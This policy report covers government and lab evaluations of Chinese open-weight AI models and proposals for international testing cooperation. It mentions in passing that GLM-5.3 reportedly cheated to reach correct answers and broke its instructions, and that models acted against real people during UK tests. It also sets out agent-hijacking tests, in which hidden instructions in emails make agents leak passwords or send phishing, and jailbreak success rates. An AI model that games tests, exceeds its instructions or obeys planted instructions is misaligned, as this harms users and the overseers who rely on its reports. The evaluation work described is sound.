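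Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks for safety evaluations. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from further training. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on September 17 CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. CAISI had finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, so its findings on Z.ai's best model were out of date about five weeks later, when GLM-5.3 was announced.

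### Counting hijacked agents

The center's test for agent hijacking is its most useful security measure for people who build on open models. Suppose the pharmacy chain in Kampala has an agent that sorts its email. Somebody sends a message that looks like an invoice but contains an instruction to forward the pharmacy's passwords. If the agent obeys, the sender has hijacked it.

CAISI explains its method most fully in the GLM-5.2 assessment. It builds a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, then tests all 12 combinations of four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instruction. For each model and combination, CAISI tries 31 publicly available attacks on practice scenarios and keeps the one that works best. It then uses that attack on new scenarios and measures how often the agent carries out the malicious task, fully or in part.

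Choosing the best attack for each model is fair, because a real attacker would do the same. If CAISI used one attack on every model, a model trained to resist that attack would look safe. Testing on new scenarios serves the same purpose as holding back questions when tuning prompts.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. But developers can train models to resist public attacks, so CAISI also used a program that generates new ones for each model. This test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

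U.S. tests in 2025 found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked. It would be 12 if the DeepSeek agent obeyed in 36 percent of scenarios and the American agents in 3 percent. It would also be 12 if the rates were 6 percent and 0.5 percent, although the risk of using the DeepSeek agent would then be much lower.

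NIST's announcement gives the ratio but not the two rates, which makes it hard to judge. A ratio is also very uncertain when its denominator is small. With 36 and 3 hijackings in 100 scenarios each, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 38. GLM-5.2's result also suggests that the DeepSeek figure doesn't apply to Chinese models in general.

The hijacking result deserves more weight than the 94 percent for jailbreaks. The pharmacy wants its agent to resist hijacking, so it will keep whatever resistance the developer built in. But someone who wants help with an attack can train the model to stop refusing, so CAISI treats its jailbreak results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

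### Objections, and what CAISI can reply

Three of the four American models in the DeepSeek assessment were closed, so the report compared closed models with open ones as much as it compared America with China. The scores in the Kimi K2 Thinking report allow a comparison of open models alone. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, losing only on the two hacking benchmarks, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven. This comparison isn't quite fair to OpenAI, because gpt-oss is much smaller. But a firm that needs weights to fine-tune can't download GPT-5, so the best American open model is the relevant alternative for that firm.

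An earlier test by outsiders also suggests that openness matters. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried an automated jailbreak on R1 with 50 harmful requests, and it worked on all 50. Among American models, the success rate was 96 percent on Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B but 26 percent on OpenAI's closed o1-preview.

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 have a related problem. CAISI tested the closed American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models with no added filters, because this is how people would use each model if they ran the open ones themselves. The results are therefore useful for advising a buyer, but they are poor evidence of whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic did. CAISI also warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might have different results.

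Each of CAISI's cost comparisons depends heavily on a single American model. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and in its announcement it generalized this to say that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. In 2026 it excluded American models that were much weaker than DeepSeek's V4 Pro or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

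Even against a single rival, whether V4 Pro is cheaper can depend on the type of work. It costs more than GPT-5.4 mini for new input but much less for input it has already processed. A task that involves reading a million tokens and writing 20,000 costs $1.81 with V4 Pro and $0.84 with GPT-5.4 mini if all the input is new. If the model has already processed 98 percent of the input, as can happen when an agent keeps rereading the same files, the task costs about $0.12 with V4 Pro and $0.18 with GPT-5.4 mini. These figures use the developers' prices, and a host in Frankfurt would set its own.

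The government's presentation of the DeepSeek report also mixes safety with trade. Commerce Secretary Lutnick described the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement lists performance, cost, security and adoption as areas in which DeepSeek lags, but only security has much to do with safety.

Lutnick's framing matches the center's assigned tasks. NIST's list includes looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems but has no equivalent task for American systems. The political tests are also one-sided. They count how often a model agrees with Beijing's claims, so an American model that repeated Washington's misleading claims would not score any worse. The results on Chinese models may still be accurate, but they can't show which country's models are more politically neutral.

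CAISI has good answers to some of these criticisms. It downloaded the public weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and published most of those settings. It checked its setup by reproducing some of the developers' own scores. For GLM-5.2's math tests, it used a special prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival and that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. It probably would not have done all this if it only wanted to embarrass China.

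The replies are weaker for PortBench, the hijacking test and both sets of safeguard questions, which are private. Outsiders can read how these tests work but can't run them. The tests of ability are also hard to repeat in full, because CAISI used versions of the American closed models with the companies' outer filters switched off. Ordinary customers can't get those versions, so almost everyone can repeat only the Chinese half of the comparison.

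### What other testers found

The best evidence of replication comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model writes attack code, the test software runs it, and the model earns up to 16 points depending on how much control it gains. The scores below are percentages of the maximum.

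| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61%, best of three attempts | 38.1% |
| CAISI and UK AISI | 24% | Not in the test | No score given |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first run | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, new settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | No rerun |
| Z.ai | No score given | About 54% | No score given |

Japan's AI safety institute came close to seriously underestimating GLM-5.3 because of how it set up its first run. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2, although other testers had described it as much stronger. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the model never submitted any code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings for how the test software passed the model's earlier reasoning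 back to it, and the average rose to 8.34. Because the institute changed all three at once, it doesn't know which one mattered.

A government that had seen only the first run would have concluded that Z.ai's newest model was nearly harmless. The institute caught the error because the result looked odd compared with other people's results, which is a good practical reason to have more than one laboratory test a model. Z.ai could also have helped, since *GLM-5.3*, its Hugging Face page for the model, gives the reasoning settings that testers need to reproduce its benchmark results.

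After Japan fixed the settings, its scores agreed well with the others. Its GLM-5.2 score is almost the same as CAISI's, and its GLM-5.3 score is close to Z.ai's. CAISI's GLM-5.3 score is higher, by about as much as one would expect from taking the best of three attempts. Rerunning the test on GLM-5.3 cost only an estimated $679 in usage fees and took about 74 hours.

In Japan's rerun, GLM-5.3 gained the highest level of control in eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The institute cautions that V8 ran without the protective layers of a real browser. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of these known flaws. But a failed test doesn't prove that an attacker with better tools would fail.

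Other testers used different tasks and reached compatible conclusions. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 on its short hacking tasks, which matches CAISI's assessment. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch AI's hacking index. Irregular, a security firm that has also tested models for American labs, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Irregular's separate finding that the model broke its instructions.

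Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so this comparison needs an outside check more than the others do.

There is little left to dispute about hacking ability, since Z.ai itself advertised it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench among the models it tried. The hijacking and political results are less certain. Other laboratories have run similar tests, but they can't rerun CAISI's own without its questions, and most of the testers above are from the United States or its allies.

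### What Chinese testers measure

Chinese testers look for partly different risks. China's national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers political content, and others cover discrimination, commercial violations and the rights of individuals. A company must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from its test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

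The last rule is a good one. CAISI's safeguard tests have no equivalent, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on them. But the Chinese standard is for services offered to the public in China, so companies test their chatbots with all their filters running. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a model behaves when someone outside China runs the weights without those filters.

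Chinese research on severe risks looks more like the American work. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested Chinese and American models under a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. The framework covered seven risks and set two limits for each, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had crossed it for biology and chemistry.

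Concordia AI started a monitoring platform in November 2025. It covers 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe, and scores them on hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It uses the same public benchmarks for American and Chinese models, so it comes closer than CAISI to treating the two countries alike.

| Risk | CAISI's assessments | China's national standard | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Concordia AI |
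|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Yes, in detail | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry | Biology questions, for GLM-5.2 | Not a main category | Yes | Yes |
| Hijacked agents | Yes, for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 | No | Not a main category | Not a main category |
| Political content | Agreement with party talking points | Violations of "core socialist values" | No | No |
| Deception or loss of control | No | No | Yes | Yes |

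The two governments' political tests apply opposing standards, but Chinese and American results on the other risks are mostly consistent. Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 finding on hacking is consistent with CAISI's finding two months later that DeepSeek's models were well behind the leading American models. The Shanghai finding is much too old to apply to GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek and CAISI also agree to some extent about DeepSeek's safeguards. In a paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024. They rated it higher with DeepSeek's external filters added. CAISI's assessment was harsher, but it compared R1 with newer American models.

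### What a neutral test would look like

Singapore's institute, for example, could test the same models, and both countries would find its results harder to dismiss. It would set the rule for choosing models before it saw any scores, perhaps the three most capable open models from each country in the past year. It would list closed models in a separate table so that readers wouldn't mistake a gap between open and closed models for a gap between countries. It would run each open model twice, once on its own and once with a freely available filter, using the same filter for every model.

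American and Chinese experts could each write half of the secret questions, and Singapore could check them for mistakes and draw from both halves at random. In the hijacking tests, every model would face the same number of attempted attacks, and Singapore would publish the number of scenarios and successful attacks instead of a ratio. It would calculate costs using one host's prices.

Political content could stay in the test if Singapore measured accuracy instead of agreement. It could collect false or misleading official claims from both governments, ask about them in English, Chinese and several other languages, and count how often each model repeats them. Beijing would probably still object to the questions, so Singapore could publish the political results separately from the figures on hacking and hijacking.

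Developers would get a week or two to check the logs of their own models before publication. They couldn't veto anything, but they could point out set-up mistakes like the one in Japan's first run.

Such a test needn't be expensive. Three attempts at ExploitBench with six models would cost about $12,000 at Japan's price for GLM-5.3, though staff and secret questions would add a good deal more. The closed models would be harder to include, because Singapore would need versions without the outer filters to measure what they can do. CAISI and UK AISI had such versions, but American companies are unlikely to lend them to a project that includes Chinese experts.

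## What can the U.S. center do with its partners?

The U.S. center's methods and its access to American companies would help a neutral test of American and Chinese models. But the center has little money to contribute, and since autumn 2026 its staff have worked more closely with the White House, which affects how much other governments can rely on its results.

### The center in late 2026

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overhead, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

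In October, Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and to Michael Kratsios, who wrote in September that dialogue with China must not drift toward global governance. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press (AP) that the center's officials were reporting informally to a White House office by November 8.

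Some critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the loss of independence is probably the bigger concern for a foreign partner, because an official in Berlin who reads a short report can't tell whether the center found little or someone removed findings.

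The center published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17 and, with the NSA and CISA, its guidance on agent incidents in October. The AP later reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had started asking about this in August, but the first claim was too sweeping by then. On November 24 the center released a draft on measuring uplift, or how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. The public can comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The Network's guidance doesn't cover such studies, so its members could contribute to this draft with very little effort.

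So the center is publishing guidance again, but the AP's complaint is still partly valid. NIST's list of the center's news includes no assessment of a particular model after September 17. The model assessments listed since the start of 2025 are all of Chinese models, with American ones included only for comparison, so partners have to look elsewhere for public test results on Nvidia's Nemotron.

### What it can require

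The center relies on voluntary agreements with five American developers and can't order anyone to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made new agreements in May 2026. The center can test these companies' models in classified environments and study versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

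Companies can benefit from working with the center. OpenAI's work with NIST turned up two previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. But cooperating with the center doesn't protect a company from action by other parts of the government. CIO Dive reported that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, even though the company was already taking part in the center's evaluations.

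An executive order of June 2026 went further, calling for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release and gives the center a role in testing them. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. However, on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. That description seems fair for the largest American companies, which now know that the government can make them withdraw models if they refuse to cooperate.

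This pressure comes from the Commerce Department's other powers, and it doesn't affect a developer in Beijing that publishes its weights. American export controls govern what leaves the United States, and they generally exempt information that is already public. The government could forbid American companies to host a Chinese model, but a host in Frankfurt could keep offering it. So far, the testing framework doesn't cover open models, even American ones.

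The center can therefore test a foreign open model only once it is available to other people too. The center can still warn them about what it finds, and a warning is more persuasive when another government has checked the result.

### Tests with Britain

The center has worked most with Britain. In late 2024, according to UK AISI, the two countries' institutes jointly tested two closed models before their release: OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

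The joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a better example for open models. Moonshot launched the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The institutes published their results on July 23, so defenders had four days to read them before anybody could download the model.

Britain's institute contributed its simulated company network with a 32-step attack, and the American center contributed a method for placing many models on one scale of ability. They also used ExploitBench, the public browser test that Japan's institute later ran. K3 scored 32 percent on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. According to NIST, K3 didn't achieve full control of the browser component in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. A hospital's security team could conclude that attackers would soon get a somewhat better free tool, though one well short of the best closed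 models.

The institutes published average scores, margins of error and the token limit. They warned that K3's overall hacking score was less certain than those of other models because it came from ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model had limited which tests they could run. Once the weights were public, either institute could run its full set of tests.

Earlier that month the institutes had reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2 in separate tests. Two teams that reach the same answer in different ways give better evidence than one team with twice the staff, and neither institute had to wait for the other.

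More work of this kind may depend on Britain. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes partnerships with the American and British governments. These should make it easier to give both countries' institutes the same access to a closed comparison model. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If the American center falters, its partners can continue without it, though they would lose its arrangements with American developers.

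### Testing without handing over secrets

Partners often can't show each other their test questions or data. In March 2026 the center, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes free software for analyzing information its owner wants to keep private. They plan to study how to test AI when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026).

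OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyze non-public information without seeing it, as ExecutiveGov explains. Typically, the owner keeps the real data on its own server and gives the researcher a made-up sample in the same format. The researcher writes a program that works on the sample and sends the program to the owner. The owner reads it, runs it on the real data and sends back only the result.

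Suppose the laboratory in Seoul wants to know how often the pharmacy chatbot gives dangerous advice in real use, but the host in Frankfurt can't lawfully send its three million conversations to Korea. The laboratory could write a program that finds answers about blood thinners and compares the doses with a pharmacist's table. The host would run it and report that, for example, 412 answers recommended too high a dose, without anyone in Seoul reading about a customer's illness.

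The same method could help institutes check each other's grading. If CAISI had 500 secret hacking tasks, Japan's institute could send its own judge, the program that grades the answers. CAISI would run the judge on its stored transcripts and report how many grades differed from its own, say 35, without revealing the tasks. Open weights make this simpler because the model isn't secret, so the institutes don't also have to satisfy its owner.

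The method has two weaknesses. A program can leak private information through its results, so the owner has to inspect both the code and the output. The researcher also has to trust that the owner ran the program on the real data. Friendly institutes can probably accept that, but the United States and China would want a third country or tamper-resistant hardware to verify the run. The OpenMined agreement also covers only research. NIST mentions measuring workers' productivity as one use, and it names no foreign partner in its announcement.

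### Four arrangements

#### Joint retesting

Joint retesting of widely used open models would be the easiest arrangement to start, because it would extend what CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. The partners would keep a list of perhaps ten models, chosen by downloads and derivatives, regardless of country. Two institutes would compare hashes to confirm that they had the same weights, run the same short set of tests on separate equipment, and compare logs before publishing. They would repeat this every three months, or sooner if a model suddenly became popular.

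At Japan's price of $679 per run for GLM-5.3, two institutes could each run ten models through ExploitBench four times a year for about $54,000 in total. If the American center assigned three engineers, its share would be about $780,000 a year, nearly all of it salaries. That is a lot for an office with $10 million, but the joint testing wouldn't need a treaty or a new law.

Japan's experience supports frequent retesting. On October 2, 2026, its institute reported, based on GLM-5.2, that the spread of advanced attack skills to open models was limited. Four weeks later it published much higher scores for GLM-5.3, as 日本時事新聞 reported. The institute also proposed a way to use such results, called AI-MEVIS. A company would check whether it runs software versions with flaws that a model had exploited in testing, and consider this when deciding what to patch first. The institute hasn't yet tested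 whether this leads to better decisions.

Running hacking tests with partners is risky because the tests are themselves dangerous. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real people during UK AISI's tests. Each additional laboratory that runs such tests is another place an agent could escape from. New partners should therefore start with harmless tasks on machines without an internet connection.

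#### Dividing the work

Partners could also divide the testing, with each institute leading on a subject it knows well. Britain might cover attacks on simulated networks; Singapore, agents and languages; Japan, browser attacks; and the United States, agent hijacking. For each model, the partners would name a lead institute for each subject and a second one to check its work, and the others would use the results.

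Sharing assessments could save a lot of money. If a full assessment takes three months of one person's work at $20,000 a month, all ten Network members would together spend $3.6 million a year assessing the same six models. Having only two institutes assess each model would reduce that to $720,000. Better tools could reduce the cost further. UK AISI has released a program called optstop, which continues a test only where the results are still uncertain.

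If the partners divide the subjects among themselves, they would depend on each other to finish the work and publish it. A center that changes directors twice in a year, or stops publishing for a while, would leave work that no other partner had planned to cover, so each should keep enough staff to take over a subject. The partners also can't divide all of the work, since the U.S. center does some of its testing in classified environments that most of them can't enter. As long as the U.S. center's published assessments concentrate on Chinese models, someone else will have to lead on American ones.

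#### Accepting each other's results

Mutual acceptance would be more formal. Chemical regulators have had such a system since 1981. If a laboratory in one OECD country tests a pesticide by agreed methods, regulators in the other member countries accept the data and don't ask the company to repeat the test. Each government still decides whether to allow the pesticide. Some countries outside the OECD, including India and Singapore, have joined, but China has not.

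For AI, the partners would first agree on test instructions. They could start from NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that CAISI put out for comment early in 2026. Each laboratory would then run a set of harmless practice questions on the same three old open models, and its scores would have to come within, say, three points of the others'. The partners would accept measurements from any laboratory that passed and apply their own thresholds to them. The practice runs would cost little, and most of the money would go to auditors' visits to the laboratories, at perhaps $30,000 a visit.

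NIST runs a program that accredits many kinds of testing laboratories. That program and its Chinese counterpart belong to an international arrangement in which accreditation bodies recognize each other's laboratories, so the two countries already accept some of each other's test reports on ordinary products. Extending this method to tests of AI models' hacking ability would be a big step, but both countries are familiar with it.

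If partners automatically accepted each other's results, one laboratory's mistake could mislead them all, as Japan's faulty first score for GLM-5.3 could have misled ten governments instead of one. The logs contained an obvious warning sign, since the model had called the scoring tool only 19 times across 41 tasks, compared with 181 times after the correction. An acceptance rule should therefore require laboratories to report how many tasks ended without a submission, and a second laboratory should repeat any test that gives a surprising result.

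The rule would also have to fix the number of attempts at each task. Japan's institute gave GLM-5.3 one attempt, while Z.ai combined everything the model achieved over three "revisions", according to its *GLM-5.3* page. If those were three separate runs, the model had more chances in Z.ai's test, which makes the close match between the two scores less reassuring.

#### A shared incident form

A shared incident form would probably help users most, but it would be the hardest of the four to get working. The partners would adopt the OECD's fields and add the model's hash, parent model and host. Each country would name one office to receive reports. In the United States this should probably be CISA, which already takes reports of cyberattacks around the clock. The office would give each flaw a number and send its counterparts a one-line alert within a day. CAISI would try to reproduce the fault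 on the same weights and share the result with everyone. Two staff members for this would cost about $500,000 a year.

The form would be useless if nobody filed it, and neither CAISI nor its partners in the Network can compel most companies to do so. The partners would also disagree about what is urgent. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organization to set its own severity scores, and they leave a common scale for future work. The partners could begin with reports from their own laboratories about flaws in popular open models. That would give them some practice and produce a few useful alerts before any company had to take part.

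### Where to do it

Several organizations could host this work, and no single one suits all of it.

| Venue | Who takes part | What it suits | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten members, including the United States; not China | Joint retesting and division of work | No power over companies, and no incident reporting |
| OECD | Mostly rich democracies | The incident form and mutual acceptance | China is not a member |
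| ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies | National standards bodies, including the American and Chinese ones | Test methods and report formats | A standard often takes about three years |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission and companies that sell in the EU | Incident reports that the law requires | It enforces EU law on American companies |
| United Nations dialogue and scientific panel | All 193 member states in the dialogue; 40 experts on the panel | Shared definitions, with poorer countries at the table | No laboratory, and Washington opposes global governance of AI |
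| WAICO | 29 countries signed in July 2026 | Contact with countries that may rely on Chinese models | Washington sees it as a rival |

The Network is the natural place for the testing arrangements because its members have already run joint exercises. In July 2026 they met in Seoul to continue their work on best practice. The OECD has made more progress on the incident form, and it could also copy its own system for chemicals.

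ISO and IEC are slower, but they are the only technical venue in the table where American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together. The American standards institute provides the secretariat for their joint committee on AI. A report commissioned by NIST lists methods for testing AI among the subjects that urgently need standards, and describes the American approach to standards as led by the private sector. A three-year wait is far too long for a list of hacking tasks but acceptable for a report template, which shouldn't change with every new model.

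The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the six. It can demand information from developers that sell in Europe, including Chinese ones, and fine them. This makes it valuable to partners who need information that developers won't volunteer. But it is an awkward partner for CAISI because, according to NIST, CAISI's mandate is to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The two could still exchange hashes and test settings without committing the United States to European rules.

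Because of WAICO, it is unclear whether countries can work with both the United States and China. In Shanghai on July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping promised cooperation through WAICO across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) interprets WAICO as a counterweight to the United States in shaping global norms, and adds that Washington is just as focused on who gets which models. In August, the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side and stay out of Beijing's framework, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

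A rule that kept WAICO members and Network members in separate groups would be bad for safety work on open models. Ethiopia has joined WAICO, and Kenya belongs to the Network. If a Chinese model gave dangerous medical advice in Addis Ababa, pharmacies in Nairobi that used the same weights would want to know. The rule would slow that warning without removing any copies of the model. The United States could compete with WAICO for members and still exempt incident alerts and test methods from any such rule.

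### China's counterpart

China has no single office that does what CAISI or UK AISI does. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an AI summit in Paris and presented it as China's version of a safety institute. Its Chinese name, which is closer to "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", describes it better.

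*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is a study of the association based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It found that the association's main jobs were to represent China in international discussions, including those with other safety institutes, and to advise the government. The association didn't test models itself and didn't appear set up to do so. Its members include Tsinghua University, where it has its address, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science.

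The association's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible, although the exact relationship is unclear, and think the government does so largely to have a voice abroad. This was the position in June 2025, and the association may have taken on more since.

CnAISDA could be a good counterpart for talks about methods. It brings together people who understand the risks and have access to officials, and the talks would not require either government to recognize the other's test results. For testing, CAISI would do better to work with one of CnAISDA's members. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, already tests both countries' models for severe risks, and it could start by comparing scores with CAISI on harmless practice questions. If direct contact were too sensitive, Singapore or an ISO/IEC working group could collect the scores.

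The association is a poor choice for incident alerts. An alert about an escaped agent has to reach somebody who can order a company to act, and the association, as a coalition of research institutions, can't give that order. The planned government channel would be better, if it starts working.

American officials would also have to consider where information goes after they share it. The industry ministry that oversees some of CnAISDA's members also receives companies' reports of software vulnerabilities. If CAISI told the association about an unpatched flaw that an open model could exploit, it should assume that the ministry would soon know too. CAISI could safely share a hash and a test score, but it should warn the software's maker and wait for a fix before sharing the flaw.

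## Can countries compete for users and still cooperate on safety?

The United States and China are competing for the same users, and a warning that helps a Chinese developer fix its model also makes that model more attractive. American officials therefore need a reason to share any flaws with Beijing before they decide which ones to share. Several writers argue that rivals can still cooperate on safety, and that open models are a good place to start.

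Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper made the fullest case for cooperation in The Wire China in June 2026. They argue that open models spread across borders through channels that nobody can fully monitor, so the harm they cause also crosses borders. A serious incident, which they call a "Chernobyl Moment", would probably cause a public backlash in both the United States and China and hurt everyone who makes open models. Because the weights are public, researchers anywhere can check whether a model meets a standard without having to trust its developer. They propose a working group of American and Chinese technical experts, which might later write shared standards for high-risk open models.

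Castro (2025) proposes narrower cooperation in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. He directs the Center for Data Innovation, which published the Beijing workshop's statement. He would limit cooperation to harms that cross borders. China can deal alone with a self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen, but a model that automates cyberattacks endangers everybody. The two countries would track incidents together and run joint exercises in which researchers try to misuse a model, but they would not share regulations. Castro also sees a commercial reason to cooperate, because after a major failure other countries might each demand their own tests, and American and Chinese companies would have to pay for all of them.

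Castro thinks this work needs only technical competence and coordination, not political alignment. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues instead that the main obstacles are political. Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, wants both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they meet, and wants scientists to be able to attend without risking their future travel. Xiao's agenda is also wider than Castro's and includes protecting children and preparing workers for AI, partly because these subjects are less sensitive and would let the governments show goodwill.

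The argument about backlash is the weakest part of the case for cooperation. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power, although their reactors were not of the Soviet design. But when regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019, Airbus overtook Boeing as the largest maker of airliners. The result for AI would depend on whether people blamed open models in general or only Chinese ones. American officials already describe some Chinese models as dangerous, so a disaster involving Alibaba's Qwen might win customers for Nvidia's Nemotron. Makers of closed models might gain from a disaster with any open model. Governments have a stronger common interest than companies do, because they have to protect their hospitals no matter who made the model.

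The argument about checking is much better, but it applies only to what a released model can do. Nobody can tell from public weights whether the developer kept quiet about an incident, or what its next model will be able to do.

### Two small games

Two games with invented numbers illustrate why some kinds of cooperation are harder to sustain than others. In the first, two countries decide whether to send each other incident reports. For each report, the sender loses 1, in embarrassment and staff time, and the receiver gains 3. In the second, the countries decide whether to adopt common safety tests. Both gain 2 if both join, and a country that stays out gets 0. A country that joins alone loses 1, because it pays for the tests and publishes its own models' faults while its rival does neither.

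| What the countries do | Payoff to this country from incident reports | Payoff to this country from common tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both take part | 2 | 2 |
| Only this country takes part | −1 | −1 |
| Only the other country takes part | 3 | 0 |
| Neither takes part | 0 | 0 |

The incident-reporting and common-testing games differ only in the payoff to a country that doesn't take part. Such a country can still use the incident reports it receives from others, but it gets nothing from the common tests.

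If the countries exchange reports only once, each does better by withholding. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other country shares, and 0 instead of −1 if the other doesn't. So both withhold and get 0, although both would have gotten 2 by sharing.

Repeated dealing can change this. Suppose each country keeps sharing until the other withholds a report, and then stops for good. Withholding gains a country 1 today but costs it 2 in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction d of the one before, sharing is worthwhile when:

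2d / (1 − d) ≥ 1, which means d ≥ 1/3

The next round therefore has to count for at least a third as much as the present one. This weight, d, depends on how much governments care about next year and on the chance that there will be a next round. Most governments care enough about next year to meet the threshold. But if a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs has a 70 percent chance of ending the exchange first, d can't be higher than 0.3, and neither country has a reason to share. This supports Xiao's view that politics can wreck a technically sound arrangement.

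The calculation assumes that a country always finds out when the other withholds a report. If only one withheld report in four is discovered, d has to be at least two thirds. Open models make detection somewhat easier, because American companies run the same Chinese weights and may find a flaw themselves, then later learn that the developer already knew about it.

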